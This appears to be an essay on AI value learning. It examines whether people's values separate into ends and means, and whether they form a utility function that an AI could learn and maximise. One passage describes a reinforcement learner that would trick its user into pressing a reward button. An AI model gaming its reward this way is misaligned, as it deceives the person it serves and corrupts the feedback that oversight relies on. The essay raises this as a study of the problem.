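# Learning human values and maximising them: terminal goals, optimisation and when the approach can work

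## The proposal and its five premises

AI alignment is the field that studies how to get artificial systems to act in line with what people want or value. One of its oldest plans, called "the proposal" here, is to build a system that works out what people value and adopts those values as its own terminal goals, which are goals an agent pursues for their own sake. The system then maximises those values by choosing the available action that it expects to realise them best.

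The proposal is attractive because nobody has to write down human values, which nobody knows how to do, and because a system more capable than its makers might serve those values better than they could. It is less clear whether the proposal is coherent, because it relies on concepts (a terminal goal, a utility function, an agent, optimisation) that are harder to define than they seem.

### Outcomes, rewards and expected utility

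Suppose a woman called Maria has a kitchen robot that makes dinner for her and her elderly father. Tonight it can cook a fish stew, which may run late, or reheat yesterday's soup, which will be on the table at seven. An outcome is one way the evening could go: stew on time, stew late, soup on time. A utility function gives each outcome a number, in such a way that when Maria prefers one gamble over outcomes to another, the gamble she prefers has the higher average. Say stew on time gets 10, soup 7 and late stew 4. The expected utility of an action is then the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

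EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

If the stew has a 60 per cent chance of being ready by seven, cooking it scores 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6, which is higher than the soup's score. At 40 per cent it scores 6.4, which is lower. A maximiser is a system that always takes the option with the highest such score.

A policy is a rule that says what to do in each situation, for instance "cook stew if the fish arrives by five, otherwise heat soup". Reward is a number the robot receives at each step as it acts, such as one point whenever Maria presses a thumbs-up button. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which policy brings in the most reward over time. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) also lists the value function as an element of such systems. It estimates how much reward will follow in the long run from a given state. A full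 fridge on Monday earns the robot no reward, but it has a high value in this technical sense because it leads to a week of dinners. A learner that mistook this value for reward would treat the full fridge as an end rather than a means.

### Where the proposal came from

The proposal separated means from ends from the start. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped to found what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, began writing about "Friendly AI" around the turn of the century. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) divided an AI's goals into supergoals, which have intrinsic value, and subgoals, which are desirable only for their predicted results. In his worked example, an action has a net desirability of 14.81, so an event with an 83 per cent chance of leading to it inherits a desirability of 12.29, which it loses if the prediction changes. Subgoals are a convenience in this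 scheme, because an AI with enough computing power could drop them and score each action directly by its expected contribution to the supergoals. This is the same calculation as in the example of Maria's kitchen.

People fit this description less well. Yudkowsky saw no clear way to identify a single level of the human goal system as the one containing the supergoals. They might be a person's declared philosophical aims, or emotions, or pain and pleasure. So doubt about human terminal goals dates from the same time as the plan to copy them into a machine.

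At this stage the system had goals that its programmers taught it, and the worry was that they would teach it the wrong ones. In a mailing-list message under the subject line *AI: This is how we do it*, Yudkowsky suggested that a Friendly AI should regard its current goals as a probabilistic approximation to whatever those goals were meant to refer to. Otherwise, he feared, any goal would be permanently stable, however stupid, because almost every change to it would look bad when judged by that same goal. This suggestion is already close to value learning, because it treats the system's present goals as an estimate of something outside the system. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) then proposed as the target what humankind would want if it knew more and thought faster. In its example, a man named Fred asks for box A because he thinks there is a diamond in it, but the diamond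 is in box B. Giving Fred box A would fulfil his request without helping him, since he wanted the box only for the diamond.

The LessWrong forum's reference page *Value learning* credits the idea under that name to Daniel Dewey. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, rejected plain reinforcement learning because the rewards can come apart from what people value, and put in its place a maximiser that considers many possible utility functions and weights each by its probability. The kitchen shows how this works. Let the robot give even odds to two hypotheses about Maria. On the first, her utilities are the ones above. On the second she minds lateness far more, because her father takes a medicine with food at seven: late stew gets 0 and soup gets 8. Cooking the stew scores 7.6 on the first hypothesis and 6 on the second, 6.8 on average. The soup scores 7 and 8, or 7.5 on average, so the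 robot heats the soup. (The averaging presumes that both hypotheses measure utility in the same unit, and nothing in the set-up guarantees that.)

Most readers met the problem through the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who calls it the value-loading problem; the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 20* summarise it as how to cause an AI to pursue your goals. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) imagines a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness. No programming language has "happiness" as a basic term, and defining it through other human concepts doesn't solve the problem, because the definition must eventually be written in terms of mathematical operators and the contents of memory registers. Value learning is one way round this. A companion set of notes, *Superintelligence 21*, explains how it differs from reinforcement learning, which also relies on human feedback. If Maria trains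 a reinforcement learner with a thumbs-up button, it seeks thumbs-up and would gain by tricking her into pressing the button. A value learner treats each press as evidence about something else it is trying to achieve, so tricking her would only make the evidence less reliable. A commenter there objected that pressing the button creates the positive example, so extorting a press is a perfectly good generalisation from the training data. The reply was that this depends on whether the system models the press as a cause or a consequence of the outcome's being good. That seems right, but developers must then find a way to build a system with the second model rather than the first.

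The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the proposal its best-known recent form. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he starts from what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people specify an objective and the machine optimises it. He finds this model unworkable because people can seldom specify an objective completely and correctly. He replaces it with three principles: the machine's only objective is to maximise the realisation of human preferences, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate evidence about them is human behaviour. The formal version is an assistance game, in which a human and a robot share a payoff that only the human knows, and the human may act to teach the robot.

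The uncertainty matters because the robot may get more evidence. If the uncertainty could never shrink, the robot could simply average over its hypotheses and act like any other maximiser, as in the calculation above. If it can ask Maria about the medicine before it starts, it will cook stew when the first hypothesis is true and heat soup when the second is, for an average of 7.8, compared with 7.5 if it doesn't ask. Asking therefore has a positive value, and Russell argues that for related reasons such a machine will in general defer to people who want to stop it. A version of the principles in Scientific American refers to "human values" and adds that the machine has no purpose of its own. This is closer to giving the machine exactly one terminal goal, whose content it must discover, than to giving it none.

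### Ambitious and narrow value learning

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gives the strictest statement of the proposal in *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018). He defines it as learning an explicit utility function from human behaviour for an AI to maximise. The function must be a distinct part of the system. It may depend on the whole history of events, and if it does, the distinction between utility and reward matters little. The aim is to exceed human performance. Much work on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, tries only to imitate the person observed and so can at best match that person's performance.

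Shah offers this only as an answer to the question of how to define the behaviour people would want from an AI. To isolate this question, he assumes unlimited computing power and unlimited data, including data from experiments that place a person in any simulated environment with false memories of the life that led there. He also assumes, without argument, that the AI maximises expected utility. He introduces the idea in order to examine it, and he thinks ambitious value learning is difficult and probably the wrong target.

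Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, contrasted this aim with a more modest one in *Ambitious vs narrow value learning*. An ambitious system learns a person's preferences over very long-term outcomes well enough to keep pursuing them if the person died tomorrow. A narrow system learns the subgoals and instrumental values the person is pursuing now, such as getting an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or fixing a bug without introducing new ones. It does not replace the person's short-term goals with wildly different ones on the grounds that these serve their deeper values.

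An obvious objection to narrow learning is that a capable enough machine could make far better long-term plans than people do, and that people will eventually want it to. Christiano grants the objection some force but thinks narrow learning can achieve more than it first appears. People's instrumental goals include staying in effective control of their AI systems, acquiring resources, and better understanding what they want. A system could use its full abilities to pursue these goals while leaving the resources under human control. It could also help people deliberate with fewer errors, without needing to know in advance what they will conclude. Or people with good assistants might carry out very sophisticated plans themselves. He adds that the relation between narrow learning and the control of superintelligent systems is not well understood.

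Shah (2019), in *What is narrow value learning?*, uses the phrase a little differently, for any method that produces the behaviour people want within some limited domain. This includes pure imitation, which can work without explicitly representing preferences. Shah nonetheless expects any method that scales to human intelligence to infer preferences, perhaps implicitly. Christiano's version is the more useful contrast here, because a system that learns Maria's means, and checks with her when they change, can do a lot without working out her ends.

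### The five premises

The proposal in its full form needs all of the following to be true.

1. People have ends, and it is possible to tell those ends apart from the means to them.
2. These ends form one utility function, and it is right to maximise it.
3. A system can learn this function.
4. Designers can make a system take the function as its own terminal goal and keep it.
5. Maximising the function brings about what people value.

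Premise 1 depends on the concept of a terminal goal, something wanted for its own sake. Maria wants dinner at seven because of her father's medicine, and she wants him to take the medicine for his health. If the robot treats dinner at seven as the terminal goal, it will keep serving at seven after the doctor has moved the dose to nine. But it is not obvious where such a chain of reasons ends, or whether it ends at all. In the comments under a LessWrong post against the phrase "human values", one writer argues that we want to go to the shop to get food, that we want that food to meet the body's needs, and that even a value such as autonomy is instrumental.

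The second premise depends on the concept of a utility function and combines a claim about psychology with one about ethics. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, disputes the psychological claim, arguing that people have several independent objectives which do not reduce to one another. Gabriel gives a reason to be careful with the ethical claim. Reinforcement learning has the same structure as moral theories on which people should maximise the good, and it fits less easily with theories based on rights or on people having enough. Someone who adopts the maximising design has therefore taken a side in moral philosophy, perhaps without noticing. Shah offers a way to defend the premise against the objection that people are inconsistent: rank every possible sequence of actions, take the best, and find a utility function that this sequence maximises. Such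 a function exists if the ranking does. But as a commenter pointed out to him, the result then depends on what "best" means, and the construction provides no standard for judging that.

Premise 3 depends on value learning, which means inferring what people value from what they do, say or choose. Sotala, in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, notes that no satisfactory definition of human values exists, so it is unclear what would count as a correct answer. The system also needs a boundary between the person and her surroundings, to separate Maria's choices from events caused by her illness or by the robot. Another commenter on Shah's definition observed that a person with different experiences may end up with different values, which would spoil the experiments with false memories. Shah answered that anyone who believes this should give up on every scheme in which an AI optimises an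 expected utility, not only his. He suggested that one could instead start from the person as she is today, though her values may still be underdetermined from then on.

Premise 4 is separate from premise 3 because a system can know a goal without having it. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) illustrates this with contraception, which people use even though they have learned what natural selection "intended" sex to be for, because they feel no pull to act accordingly. Similarly, a machine could understand human intentions perfectly and be indifferent to them. Premise 4 depends on the concept of an agent, a system whose behaviour is explained by the goals it pursues, because only an agent can have a terminal goal. It also involves the system's ontology, the set of things and properties it uses to describe the world. If the ontology changes as the system learns, a goal stated in the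 old terms may no longer refer to anything.

Premise 5 would look trivial if the function were exactly right. In practice a system has a proxy, a function that approximates the intended one, and the result of maximising a proxy depends on how strongly the system optimises it. Shah lists problems that he can ignore by assuming unlimited resources, but that every real system faces: it might act on its function before the learning has converged, apply it in circumstances where it no longer holds, or get stuck on a poor solution.

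Leading AI laboratories in 2026 take a rather different approach from the proposal. They train a large neural network to predict text, then adjust it using written principles for how it should behave and preference data, which records judgements about which of two answers is better. Often they fit a reward model to these judgements and use its scores to change the network's weights. The reward model scores answers, whereas the proposal's function would score states of the world, and the finished network normally runs without the reward model. The training produces a policy and does not give the network an explicit utility function to maximise. The network may still acquire something that could fairly be called a goal, but its designers would have to examine that particular network to find out.

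## What makes a goal terminal

Premise 1 requires a way to tell terminal goals from instrumental ones, which a person wants because she believes they lead to something else she wants. People do this easily in daily life. Yudkowsky's *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007) begins with someone who pockets her car keys because she wants chocolate from the supermarket. When the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed the supermarket's chocolate, she takes the keys out again and orders a chocolate pizza. She needs no theory to drop one want and keep the other, but it is much harder to say what makes the two wants different.

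### Utility for outcomes, expected utility for actions

Yudkowsky first defines terminal values as those that do not depend on their expected consequences, but this definition excludes some values it should include. In his example, he wants to give his sister penicillin only because he expects it to cure her pneumonia, so giving her the drug is an instrumental value. Her survival is supposed to be a terminal value, yet he would weep and withhold the drug if saving her would cause a black hole to swallow the Earth. Because his wish for her to live also depends on its consequences, the definition would make it instrumental.

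He fixes this by describing a bare maximiser, like the one that chose between stew and soup in Maria's kitchen. In his example, the sister's survival has utility 1 and her death has utility 0. She survives with probability 0.9 if she gets penicillin and 0.3 if she doesn't, so the two actions have expected utilities of 0.9 and 0.3, and the system gives her the drug. Only outcomes have utilities. Actions have expected utilities, a different type of quantity, which the system calculates from the utilities of outcomes and its beliefs. If it came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, the expected utility of giving her the drug would fall, but the utility of her survival would stay at 1.

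The black hole is no longer a problem, because an outcome in this system includes everything that follows from the action. "She recovers" and "she recovers and the Earth is destroyed" are different outcomes with different utilities, and neither has further consequences.

Yudkowsky uses the difference in type between utilities and expected utilities against a familiar argument that everyone is selfish. A philosopher claims that a mother who helps her son really wants the pleasant belief that he is doing well. When told of a mother who dies pushing her son out of the path of a truck, the philosopher answers that she must still have valued that choice above the others. The original claim was about utilities, and it implies that she would be indifferent between any two futures in which she had the same state of mind. The answer is about the expected utility of an action, and a maximiser always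 chooses the action with the highest expected utility, whatever it cares about. This difference matters for value learning because knowing that Maria chose an action does not tell us which part of the expected outcome she chose it for.

This simple system has no instrumental values, because actions lead straight to outcomes with no events in between. They return once the system represents causes. If an event B tends to lead to C however B comes about, a planner who wants C can look for a way to bring about B, which is much faster than examining every possible sequence of actions. But this shortcut can fail. Someone who wants to drive to the supermarket needs to get into her car, but she wouldn't rip the door off with a steam shovel to do it. A good planner notices such cases, discards the stored value of B and recalculates.

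Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences*, an entry on a website that explains ideas in AI alignment, adds a test that treats reality as a web of events joined by cause and effect. An event's terminal value can usually be assessed from the event alone, or at most from the history up to some point, and later events don't change it. An event's instrumental value depends on what follows, so adding up instrumental values can count the same good more than once. In Maria's house, dinner at seven leads to the medicine, which leads to her father's health. Suppose that his health is worth 10, and that each step is necessary and certain to work. Dinner and the medicine then each have an instrumental value of 10, and adding all three values gives 30, although only 10 is at stake. A robot that learned all three as separate terminal goals would give this routine three times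 its proper weight against everything else Maria wants.

The test works best when the value of an outcome can be divided neatly among the events in it, which isn't always possible. For example, an apology may be worth very little if the person who made it repeats the offence the next day. Its value depends on the person's later behaviour, but we wouldn't call it a means to that behaviour.

### Final and intrinsic value

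Philosophers often contrast instrumental value with intrinsic value. Korsgaard (1983), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, argued that this treats two separate contrasts as one. The first is between final goods, which people value as ends, and instrumental goods, which they value as means. The second is between intrinsic goods, which have their goodness in themselves, and extrinsic goods, which get it from another source.

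Something can be valuable for its own sake (final value) without being valuable because of its internal properties alone (intrinsic value). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) gives the philosopher Shelly Kagan's example of the pen with which Abraham Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation. The pen may well be valuable for its own sake, but its value comes from its history, and a physically identical pen would lack it. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, in *A Distinction in Value* (1999), state the general claim as "There are final values that are not intrinsic", and name Korsgaard and Kagan among those who argue for it. Others dispute the claim. Perhaps the fact that Lincoln signed with this pen has final value, rather than the pen, in which case the history is part of the valuable thing itself.

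A machine can make a mistake here whichever side is right. Suppose Maria cooks in a pot that belonged to her late mother. A robot that took "for its own sake" to mean "for its physical properties" could replace the pot with a perfect copy and count no loss. To avoid this, the robot needs a utility function that depends on the pot's history as well as its present state. Shah's definition of ambitious value learning allows such a function.

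Korsgaard points out that merging the contrasts also produces an opposite mistake. If everything extrinsically good is a means, then anything that is good because it is pleasant is merely a means to pleasure. Maria's father eats chocolate because he likes the taste. He would stop wanting it if it stopped tasting good, but it doesn't follow that he wants a separate thing called pleasure and uses chocolate to get it. A robot that drew this conclusion might offer him a pill that produced the pleasure without the chocolate. If he accepted the pill, that would be some evidence that the robot was right.

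Pakaluk, in *Distinguished Distinctions* (2007), objected that one of Korsgaard's contrasts concerns how people value things and the other concerns what has value, so they may not be distinctions within the same thing. Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, repairs this by applying both contrasts to how people value things and to the value things have. Penicillin had instrumental value for thousands of years before anyone knew what it could do, so a thing can be a means without anyone valuing it as one. Langton also restricts instrumental valuing to valuing a thing for its effects. In her example, Rudolph values his wedding ring because of its association with his marriage. He values it neither simply for its own sake nor for its effects, which sometimes include unease when he flirts.

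Rudolph's attitude doesn't obviously fit into a list of ends and means. *Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* (2009) further distinguishes what a concern is ultimately for from what contributes value to something larger. Maria wants her father to be healthy for his sake. He is the one she cares about, though his health isn't a means of producing him. A utility function can accommodate all of this by assigning numbers to sufficiently detailed outcomes, but a learner told to sort everything into ends and means would have to get these cases right before it could write the function down.

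### Whether ends come before means

Yudkowsky's system starts with a utility function and derives its plans from it. A traditional argument, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, supports this order for goodness in general. For example, helping people in need is good because it is good that their needs are met, and that may be good because it brings them pleasure. If each thing gets its goodness from the next, the argument goes, the chain must end in something whose goodness doesn't come from anything else.

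The philosopher Monroe Beardsley denied this. He held that all value is extrinsic, partly because he thought nobody could know that a thing had intrinsic value. The encyclopedia's objection is fair, since our inability to know this wouldn't show that nothing has such value. But wants could still form a circle. Maria's father may walk to stay healthy and want to stay healthy so that he can walk. If no outcome had any utility of its own, a maximiser would score all outcomes the same and have no basis for choosing. The proposal therefore needs the chain to stop somewhere, though this doesn't prove that people's actual wants do.

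In *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), the American pragmatist John Dewey (not the Daniel Dewey who wrote on value learning) argues that ends arise within activity rather than coming before it. He calls them ends-in-view and describes them as "terminals of deliberation", foreseen consequences that influence a person's deliberation and conclude it by prompting her to act. On this account, as Sudarminta (2014) puts it, nobody can determine an end-in-view apart from the means actually available.

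The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* gives the example of a woman who enjoys ice cream but discovers that it gives her a stomach ache. She could give it up, take pills, or buy a lactose-free kind, so she considers whether the pills have side effects and how the substitute tastes. After deliberating, she settles on the lactose-free ice cream, a new end that she holds provisionally until she finds out how well it suits her.

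A defender of the formal definition can describe the same case without any new end. The woman always wanted a pleasant taste and no pain, and she changed her plan when she learned a fact about lactose. To challenge the definition, Dewey needs a case in which the standard a person judges by changes too, and his account of infancy seems to be one. A newborn cries from impulse, without any aim. It notices that food follows, and later cries in order to get food, so it has acquired an aim without deriving it from an earlier one. The defender could say that the baby wanted relief from hunger from the start and only discovered how to get it. But then "want" has to cover impulses that involve no idea of an outcome, and it becomes less clear that there is a definite utility function to learn.

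The pragmatists also observed that an end in one context is a means in another. This is a weaker objection, since one thing can be both, but it does count against any attempt to classify whole activities as either ends or means.

### Ngo's argument that the distinction is confused

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, goes further than Dewey and argues that the distinction between terminal and instrumental goals is itself confused. He draws an analogy with genes. If we classified genes as though evolution had goals, instrumental genes would be those that help an organism reproduce, and terminal genes would be the payload that the others exist to pass on. No genes are terminal in this sense. Some evolved first, later ones came to depend on them, and the early ones are now hard to replace without breaking what came after. Yet if we labelled some genes that almost never change as terminal,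 such as the ones for chlorophyll in plants, we would correctly "predict" that other genes will evolve in ways that help to spread them.

Ngo thinks human values grew in a similar way. People start with some early values and develop strategies for achieving them. Those strategies become entrenched and lead to further strategies. An observer can describe the result by saying which goals have power over others and which the person could most easily replace. The word "terminal" adds nothing to this description, except for someone who has reshaped her own goals to fit the theory of terminal goals.

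That is a description, and a person still has to decide what to do when her goals conflict. Ngo tentatively suggests that goals can gain by trading with one another, so she should look for ways to let them cooperate, including new compromise goals that keep the most important parts of each. He contrasts this with the view he finds in Bostrom, that an agent first accumulates resources and later spends them on whatever it values. In Ngo's picture, people develop their values while accumulating resources, so their later values can be richer than the ones they started with.

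Critics of the argument reply that instrumental goals depend on beliefs in a way that terminal goals don't. Someone who eats spinach only because she thinks it is healthy may stop if she learns that it isn't. Someone who eats chocolate for the taste needs no such belief, and may still want it while knowing that it is bad for her. A false belief can also make an instrumental goal a mistake, whereas a terminal goal taken by itself can't be mistaken in this way. This seems to me the right objection, because a goal can strongly influence what someone does and still depend on a belief. For example, Maria may plan every evening around dinner at seven, but could give that up after one call from the doctor.

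The belief test is less reliable than the spinach example suggests. Korsgaard thought that people value some things, such as luxurious instruments, for their own sakes but only on condition that they are useful. Maria may treasure a handmade knife and lose interest in it once it no longer cuts. Her attitude depends on a belief about its usefulness, even though she never wanted it only for slicing onions. The test can also fail in the other direction. Dewey describes food taboos that begin with a reason, perhaps a disaster that people blamed on eating the food, and survive after everyone has forgotten the reason. Such an aversion no longer depends on the old belief, so the test would now count it as terminal. Ngo could fairly cite this as an example of a strategy that hardened.

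Instrumental goals don't always harden into terminal ones. One critic points out that many people never learn to love their jobs, even after years of working for the sake of other things. People also love some activities the first time they try them, before those activities have served any other purpose, so hardening can't explain all human values. Goals that formed early don't always last longest, either. Another critic notes that competition pushes very different agents towards similar instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources, while leaving their terminal goals free to vary. Across a population, instrumental goals may therefore be more stable than terminal ones.

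Ngo's conclusion that there are no terminal genes is open to dispute, because it depends on treating the evolution of the whole species as the agent. If we instead treat an individual gene variant as the agent, there is a payload, namely the variant itself, which spreads or dies out. This doesn't refute Ngo, but the analogy settles little until we know which thing is supposed to have the goals.

One critic accepts Ngo's account of how values grow but denies that people should welcome it. The critic imagines a small research charity that grows into a giant corporation and picks up new goals on the way, such as profit, good publicity and beating its rivals. If the founders could have pressed a button that prevented this drift at no cost and kept all the resources for the original purpose, the critic suggests that they should have pressed it. If so, more rational agents might separate ends from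 means much more sharply than people do now. Ngo compares new goals to new employees, whom a company can't hire without giving them some influence over its culture. The critic answers that in small cases we can work out what to do directly from a goal, and asks why larger plans should require new goals.

I find the button persuasive for the charity, which had a definite purpose to protect, but much less so for a child. Ngo says that children start with underspecified values. If that is right, there may be no fact about whether a love of mathematics at thirty fulfils or goes against what the child wanted at five, and preventing all drift would also keep the child's values underspecified.

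### A miser, an honest employee and a mathematician

Langton's miser foolishly values money for its own sake, although it is useful only for what it buys. Suppose the government announces that his banknotes will be worthless next month. If he goes on counting them happily, the notes were an end for him. If he rushes to change them for gold, he seems to have wanted them for their purchasing power, so by the belief test they were instrumental. But he never intended to buy anything, so they served no further goal. Korsgaard may describe him best, as someone who values wealth as an end on condition that it could be used. His case also shows that an end need not be good, since a machine that learned his terminal goals correctly would help him hoard.

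Honesty raises a different problem. Imagine an employee whose job rewards lying. She was brought up to be honest for its own sake, but she reflects, decides that honesty is only a means to doing good, and begins to deceive people for the greater good. Did she discover what honesty had been for her all along, or did one of her ends overthrow another? Her behaviour is the same in both cases. Yudkowsky suggests probing values with dilemmas of the form "Would you do X if Y?", and one could ask what she would have done earlier if a harmless lie were certain to stay secret. He also warns that misleading dilemmas and faulty arguments make this kind of inquiry unreliable. Here it has a further hazard, because thinking about the question may be what changes her answer. (Honesty also concerns what she does herself, so an outcome would have to include her own lie as well as its effects.)

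A mathematician who says she does research for its own sake might carry on with less enthusiasm if she learned that her theorem would never have an application. Suppose proving it is worth 3 to her in itself and another 5 for its expected uses. If she stops expecting any uses, the 3 remains. The belief test should work this way in mixed cases, by removing the belief and seeing what value is left. The same activity can have both terminal and instrumental value, and the distinction applies to her reasons for pursuing it.

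Even these reasons are hard to separate. If she learned that someone else proved the theorem last year, she might stop at once, which would suggest that she wanted to be first, or wanted the truth to be known, more than she wanted to do the work. Valuing something as an end can also make it more useful as a means. In *Educational Values*, a chapter of *Democracy and Education*, Dewey argues that students should at some point appreciate every subject for its own sake, arithmetic as much as poetry, because those who never do will be less able to use it when they need to. A robot that treated the enjoyment of research as a distraction and removed it might make the research worse.

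### How sharp the division has to be

A modest form of Premise 1 survives these objections. Some wants plainly depend on others, since no one in Maria's house would miss dinner at seven for its own sake, and some plainly don't, or not in the same way. Many other wants are mixed, conditional or still forming, and I see no reason to expect more information to sort all of them into one group or the other. Dewey and Ngo are right that people often work out what they want while pursuing it.

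Whether this is enough depends on how a system uses the division between ends and means. A rough division is enough for a robot that keeps asking Maria and lets her overrule it. If the robot mistakes dinner at seven for an end, she can correct it by telling it about the new dose. She can also stop it from throwing away her mother's pot if it mistakes the pot for a means, provided that it asks before acting.

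The full proposal is more demanding, because the system maximises what it has learned without a person checking it first. A theorem addresses how bad the result can be when a maximiser classes a means as an end. If the system classes an end as a means, it discards the end as soon as it finds an easier way to get whatever it thinks the end was for. A design that fixes its goals permanently can't correct either error later. It therefore needs a sharp division between means and ends, at least among the wants that carry much weight in its utility function, and that division must hold in situations very unlike those in which people formed the wants. People can supply a rough division, but they may be unable to give a sharper one for many of their most important wants.

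## Whether a person's values form a utility function

Suppose Maria can tell her ends from her means well enough for the robot's purposes. Under Premise 2, these ends also form a single utility function, meaning one set of numbers captures every trade-off she makes between her father's health, her own evenings and her mother's pot. The usual case for this premise combines a theorem from the 1940s with an argument that people whose preferences violate the theorem's conditions will lose things they value.

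### The axioms and the theorem

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern studied preferences between lotteries, meaning gambles with known probabilities. They proved that a person's preferences fit a utility function if and only if they meet certain conditions, or axioms. The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, lists four. For Maria's dinners they come to this:

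- Completeness: given any two lotteries, she prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she likes stew at least as much as soup, and soup at least as much as an omelette, then she likes stew at least as much as an omelette.
- Independence: if she prefers stew to soup, she also prefers a 30 per cent chance of stew to a 30 per cent chance of soup, when the other 70 per cent brings the same omelette either way.
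- Continuity: if she prefers stew to soup and soup to burnt toast, then some gamble between stew and burnt toast is better than soup, and some other gamble between them is worse.

The proof also gives a way to find the numbers. We can assign 10 to stew on time and 4 to late stew, and ask Maria what chance of the stew being on time would make her indifferent between cooking it and having soup for certain. If she answers 50 per cent, soup gets 7, as in the earlier example. The 10 and the 4 were arbitrary, because the theorem does not fix the scale's zero point or unit. This is why the robot's two hypotheses about Maria were not guaranteed to share a unit when it averaged over them.

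A person has a utility function of this kind for a robot to discover only if her preferences meet the axioms. If they do, she already maximises expected utility, even if she never thinks in numbers. The question is therefore whether people's preferences meet the axioms, or would if people thought harder.

### Paying to go round in a circle

The best-known argument for obeying the axioms is the money pump. Suppose Maria compares dinners on taste, healthiness for her father and how little work they take, and prefers whichever of two dishes is better on at least two of these. Stew tastes best, then soup, then an omelette. Soup is healthiest, then the omelette, then stew. The omelette takes the least work, then stew, then soup. She therefore prefers stew to soup, soup to the omelette, and the omelette to stew, which violates transitivity.

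A neighbour who has all three dishes offers to trade. Maria starts with the omelette and pays a penny to swap it for soup, another to swap the soup for stew, and a third to swap the stew for the omelette. She now has the dinner she started with and three pence less, and the neighbour can offer the same trades again.

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook on decision theory, identifies a serious flaw in this version. If Maria knows the neighbour's plan, she can work backwards. She knows that once she has the stew she will swap it for the omelette, so accepting the stew means ending up with the omelette and losing three pence. She would rather keep the soup, so she pays one penny for it and stops trading.

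The textbook then fixes the money-pump argument. Maria now starts with the stew. Her neighbour will offer to swap it for soup and, if she refuses, for the omelette. She can instead pay him a penny now to go away. She reasons that if she refused the soup she would accept the omelette, which she likes less, so she would take the soup. Her choice is therefore between ending up with soup and paying a penny to keep the stew. She pays, although she could have kept the stew for free by refusing both offers.

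Even here she could decide at the start to refuse everything and then stick to her decision. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* makes a related objection to the standard version, in which the agent treats each choice as if it were her last. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Synchronic and Diachronic*, describes the long-standing objection that people can avoid exploitation without fixing whatever is irrational about a cycle, and argues that it also applies to a newer form of the pump. If this is right, losing money is at most a symptom of the problem, and we need some other reason to call the cycle a mistake.

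### From avoiding losses to having a utility function

Even if the repaired pump shows that Maria would be better off without her cycle, it doesn't show what she should put in its place. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, which defends arguments of this kind, grants that any consistent ordering of pizza toppings would keep a person from paying to end up where they started. Maria could remove her cycle by reversing any one of her three preferences, but each reversal puts a different dish at the top, so a robot that knew only that she ought to be consistent couldn't tell which dinner to make.

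The money-pump argument also doesn't show that people are consistent now. Thornley points out that philosophers use money pumps to argue that rationality requires the axioms, while writers on AI safety use them to predict that advanced machines will obey the axioms. Neither conclusion is about the values people actually have, and there is good evidence that many people violate the axioms.

The economist Maurice Allais devised the standard example, which the textbook gives with an urn of 80 red balls, 19 green and 1 blue. A person first chooses between £1,000 whatever the colour, and a gamble that pays £1,000 on red, £1,200 on green and nothing on blue. She then faces a second choice in which red pays nothing either way. Here she can have £1,000 on green or blue, or else £1,200 on green and nothing on blue. Many people take the certain £1,000 in one case and the chance of £1,200 in the other.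 But within each choice red pays the same under both options, so a maximiser can ignore it, and what remains is one question asked twice:

Is 0.20 × U(£1,000) greater than 0.19 × U(£1,200) + 0.01 × U(£0)?

No utility function for money allows a person to answer yes the first time and no the second.

The economist Mark Machina gives an example of a preference that is hard to dismiss as confused. A mother has one treat and two children, Abbie and Ben, and she would rather toss a coin for it than simply give it to either of them. If the outcomes are "Abbie gets it" and "Ben gets it", the expected utility of the coin toss is the average of the utilities of those two outcomes, so it can't be higher than both. Yet few people would call her irrational for wanting to be fair.

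The textbook's answer is that the outcomes leave out something the mother cares about. "Abbie gets it by a fair draw" and "Abbie gets it because her mother chose her" are different outcomes and can have different utilities. Similarly, losing with the blue ball after turning down a sure £1,000 may be worse than losing when no sure prize was on offer. This seems the right way to describe the mother, but measuring her utilities by von Neumann's method would then require offering her a lottery between "Abbie gets it without a lottery" and "Ben gets it without a lottery", which is logically impossible. Including more of what people care about in the outcomes therefore makes it harder to apply the theorem that was supposed to justify the utilities.

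### Any behaviour maximises something

Redescription can also go too far. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, Shah shows that if outcomes are whole histories of the world, any behaviour maximises some utility function. For any policy, we can define a function that gives an action a utility of 1 if the policy would choose it after the events so far, and 0 otherwise. The policy scores 1 at every step, so no other policy can do better. A robot that only twitches maximises a function of this kind, though it is hard to think of the robot as wanting anything.

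Maria also maximises a utility function when she pays three pence for her own omelette, if the function ranks that exact sequence of trades above all others. The claim that she has a utility function is then true, but it doesn't help a value learner, because a robot that adopted this function as its goal would have nothing to improve as long as she kept doing whatever she was disposed to do.

The claim would be informative again if utility depended only on a snapshot of the world at one moment. But Shah notes that snapshots can't capture everything people care about. In the example of the mother's coin, a snapshot of Abbie eating the treat doesn't show how she got it. The theorem doesn't specify how much history to include.

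According to the textbook, this is not a serious problem. Many respectable scientific theories are untestable in isolation, and we can test this one once we make assumptions about what people believe and want. For example, we can safely assume that players at the world chess championship want to win. That is a fair defence of the theory as psychology, but it is less useful to someone designing a value learner, who wanted the theory's help in finding out what people want and now has to assume part of the answer first.

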